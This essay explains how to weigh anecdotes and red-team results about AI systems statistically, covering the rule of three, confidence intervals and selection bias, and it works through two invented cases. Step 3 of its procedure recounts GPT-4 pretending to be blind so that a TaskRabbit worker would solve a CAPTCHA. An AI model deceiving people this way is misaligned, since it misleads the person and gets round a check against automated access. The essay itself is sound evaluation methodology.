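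Researchers who study animals have long had trouble with memorable cases. *How to Report Anecdotal Observations?* suggests that "anomaly" may be a better word than "anecdote" for a rare observation, because it reminds people to compare the observation with typical behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes ape-language research that lacked this comparison. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often apt combinations would occur by chance among all her signs. Nim Chimpsky's lack of grammar became clear only when the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything Nim signed, including a string of 16 signs that mostly repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat".

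Reports of successes from AI enthusiasts and failures from critics don't show how often a system succeeds, even when taken together. Courts rely on two opposed parties to bring out all the evidence, and enthusiasts and critics do something similar. But over a billion uses, a system that succeeds 1% of the time and one that succeeds 99% of the time would each give both sides millions of examples, so the public would learn only that the system sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

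A failure is much more informative when the tester reports the number of attempts, though it may support a lower harm rate rather than a higher one. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a model that receives 520 dangerous requests and gives one harmful answer. If its harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, this result favours the lower rate by nearly 7 to 1, because a rate of 1% would produce about five harmful answers on average. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1.

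### What 100 failures in a row can show

Sometimes the report is that a system never succeeded. If its success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. A tester can find the highest rate that such a run leaves reasonably open by setting this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 100 failures and no successes, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after n failures is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The same rule limits the failure rate after a series of flawless runs, as in the discussion of aviation safety. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to every surgeon, because an operation that has gone well for every patient so far may still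 be dangerous. The article takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

The 3% is a limit and shouldn't be used as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits in later decisions out of caution can backfire. If a hospital's nurses are known to make errors in 2% of routine calculations and a chatbot has made none in 100, a manager who assumes a 3% error rate for the chatbot will keep the nurses, although the chatbot is probably more accurate. Winkler and colleagues would have the manager combine the result with whatever else is known about the chatbot. Without such knowledge, the estimate is uncertain, since two standard ways of representing complete ignorance put the chatbot's expected error rate at about 1% and 0.5%.

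The rule applies only to the conditions the tester tried. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that found no harmful outputs at one temperature setting and four at another. Anyone who used only the first setting could have calculated a reassuring limit that did not apply to the second. Likewise, 100 failures by a model without tools put no limit on what it could do with tools.

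Kaur makes the same point about the choice of questions. If a model gives no harmful answers on a test, that result puts no limit on harm in real use unless the test questions resemble the real ones. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 messages from real users and found that the benchmark questions were more than three times as similar to one another as to the messages. The messages were mostly ordinary, so the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers write.

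A search that finds nothing is more informative if it is known to work. Kaur recommends trying it first on a model that certainly has the ability. In one of Kaur's examples, a search reports success 90% of the time when a model has the ability and 10% of the time when it doesn't. A single failure of that search favours the absence of the ability by 9 to 1. If the search instead reports success 85% of the time when the ability is absent, a failure favours absence by only 1.5 to 1.

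### A procedure for judging one case

The following steps lead from a reported case to a claim that the evidence supports.

1. Restate the claim with the model's version, the date, the kind of task, the conditions and the implied rate. *Frontier Lag* estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts of papers that test language models draw conclusions about "AI" in general. It imagines a study of GPT-4o mini, with no reasoning, tools or web search, which becomes "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" in the abstract and "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" in the news.
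2. Ask how someone came to choose the case. It matters how many attempts there were, how many people were trying, and whether anyone would have reported the opposite result. If nobody will say, work out the likelihood ratio for several plausible numbers of attempts.
3. Read the whole transcript. GPT-4 became notorious for pretending to be blind so that a worker hired through TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. The full transcript isn't public, so nobody outside can tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.
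4. Repeat the task on a current model, first with the original prompt and then with rewordings and new tasks of the same kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating one prompt measures only how the model does on that prompt.
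5. Estimate the success rate and give a confidence interval.
6. Choose the standard that fits the decision. Anyone who plans to run new tests should do this before step 4, because it determines which prompts, tools and budgets to use.
7. Write down the strongest claim that survives.

Many reports fail at step 2 or 3, and checking those steps takes only a few questions. A reader who can't get answers can stop there and treat the case as evidence only that the system sometimes succeeds or sometimes fails.

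### Matching the standard to the decision

Different decisions depend on different claims, so the same case can be decisive for one person and nearly irrelevant to another.

| Decision | What the person needs to know | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model needs safeguards against attackers | Whether it can do the dangerous task at all, given the help an attacker could provide | One genuine success, or a thorough search that found none |
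| Whether to use a system whose answers are easy to check | Whether it succeeds often enough to make repeated attempts affordable | pass@k and the cost of each success |
| Whether to buy a system for daily work | How often it succeeds on the buyer's tasks, with the buyer's staff | An average over a sample of those tasks |
| Whether to let a system act where a mistake could be ruinous | Whether serious failures are rarer than a stated limit | A very large number of runs, or restrictions that make the failure impossible |

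NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, says that an evaluation's purpose should shape every later choice. Testers should always grade different models the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompts depends on whether they want to measure each model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.

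The decision also determines how strong the evidence must be. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If the regulator initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the evidence should favour safety by at least 100 to 1 before release. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "safe" means half that, a test of 915 independent prompts with no harmful answers is enough. If "unsafe" means 0.01%, the regulator needs 92,097. A person choosing a chatbot to suggest recipes can accept much weaker evidence, because a bad choice does little harm and is easy to reverse.

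### An invented viral failure

Suppose a screenshot of a popular chatbot spreads online with the caption "AI can't count days." Somebody asked the chatbot for the date ten days after 25 February 2027, and it answered 6 March. The correct answer is 7 March.

The restated claim is that this version of the chatbot, at its default settings, almost never adds days to a date correctly. The person posted the screenshot because the answer was funny, and wouldn't have posted a correct one. If people ask the chatbot 10 million such questions a month and it gets one in 10,000 wrong, there are 1,000 mistakes a month to choose from. The screenshot is therefore about as likely to appear if the chatbot is excellent as if it is terrible.

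The full conversation shows that the user had earlier been planning a wedding in 2028, a leap year, for which 6 March would have been the right answer. But the user clearly asked about 2027, so this is a real failure. It refutes any claim that the chatbot always gets dates right, and it suggests that the chatbot may have trouble with leap years.

The chatbot version in the screenshot is still current, so a reader replays the conversation 20 times and gets the right answer 19 times, a success rate of 95%. The simplest textbook formula for a confidence interval gives 85% to 105%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such formulas, which rest on the central limit theorem, when there are fewer than a few hundred results. The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval is an alternative that runs from roughly 75% to 99.9% here, though it is often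 wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Jeffreys and Wilson intervals performed best on small tests with yes-or-no results. The Wilson interval here is 76% to 99%. All these methods rule out a success rate near zero.

The 20 replays test only one conversation, so the reader writes 100 new questions with different wordings, dates and periods of up to 60 days, and asks each one in a fresh conversation. Because of the screenshot, the reader has 25 of them cover periods that include the end of February. The chatbot gets 22 of those 25 right (88%, with an exact interval from 69% to 97%) and all 75 of the others. By the rule of three, its error rate on questions like the other 75 is below about 4%. Only about 8% of randomly chosen periods of this length would include the end of February, so the chatbot would probably get about 99%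 of ordinary questions right.

That is good enough for someone who wants to know when a parcel will arrive. A law firm that could lose a case by missing a deadline should use a calendar program instead. The caption is false, and the strongest claim the test supports is that this version, at its default settings in the month of the test, usually added days correctly but made mistakes on three of 25 questions that crossed the end of February.

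### An invented announcement of success

Suppose a company announces that its AI agent rewrote an old payroll program in a modern programming language overnight, without human help, for $400. Newspapers then report that AI can now replace old business software by itself.

The announcement describes one program, one version of the agent and one budget. The agent succeeded in that the new program passed all the tests written for the old one. The newspapers' version covers business software in general and implies that the agent usually succeeds.

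When a journalist asks how the company chose this example, it replies that the agent tried 40 programs once each and completed six. If the company had refused to answer and the journalist had guessed that there were 40 attempts, the reported success would have favoured a 50% success rate over a 1% rate by only 3 to 1. Six successes in 40 attempts are very unlikely at either rate, and tens of thousands of times more likely at a rate of 15%. The procedure calls for an estimate because comparing two rates can't show that a third is much more plausible. The exact interval for the success rate is 6% to 30%.

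The transcript shows that the agent didn't tamper with the tests, but an engineer stepped in once to tell it which of two conflicting rules to use for rounding wages. Anyone who knew the company's policy could have told it this, so the help takes little credit away from the agent, though the description "without human help" is wrong.

Independent testers then put the rounding rule in the instructions and run the current version on the announced program ten times. It succeeds seven times (interval 35% to 93%). They also give it one attempt at each of 20 similar programs from other companies, and it completes two (interval 1% to 32%). The agent is fairly dependable on the program the company chose to announce and usually fails on others like it.

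A small firm with one old program and a thorough set of tests might reasonably spend $400 on one attempt. It shouldn't assume that ten attempts, at a cost of $4,000, will probably produce a success. The agent may be able to convert a few programs nearly every time and the rest never, so every attempt at the firm's program could fail. A bank that has to replace 50 programs by a fixed date can't depend on the agent. But a forecaster learns something important from the first genuine success, whatever the agent's success rate.

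The evidence still supports the claim that this version of the agent can convert the announced program when given one written rule and about $400 per attempt, and that it probably succeeds at least a third of the time. It tried each of the 20 similar programs once and converted two.

### Weak points in the procedure

The intervals assume independent results, but test questions often share a template or a topic, so a model that gets one wrong is likely to get similar ones wrong too. Suppose a tester reports no successes on 100 questions, consisting of ten versions each of ten problems. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 between versions of the same problem would raise the rule-of-three limit from 3% to between 4% and 6%, depending on the correction method. Kaur adds that an expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each one in response to the last answer, has run one trial, not 100.

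Counting the wrong unit causes similar confusion. According to Kaur, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. If it counted a prompt whenever any of the five responses was harmful, then between four and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is what matters to them, and the report doesn't give it.

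Families of tasks also lack clear boundaries. One tester might include "the third Tuesday after Easter" among questions about adding days to a date, while another might leave it out, and the two could honestly report very different success rates. NAAIMES advises evaluators to define what they are measuring and list what they have excluded. This lets readers see the disagreement but doesn't settle it. As with any other standard, evaluators should choose the definition before they see the results.

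Finally, a developer may replace the model shown in a screenshot before anyone can repeat the test, and results from the new version can't show whether the original mistake was typical or rare. Even a careful result may be out of date within months.
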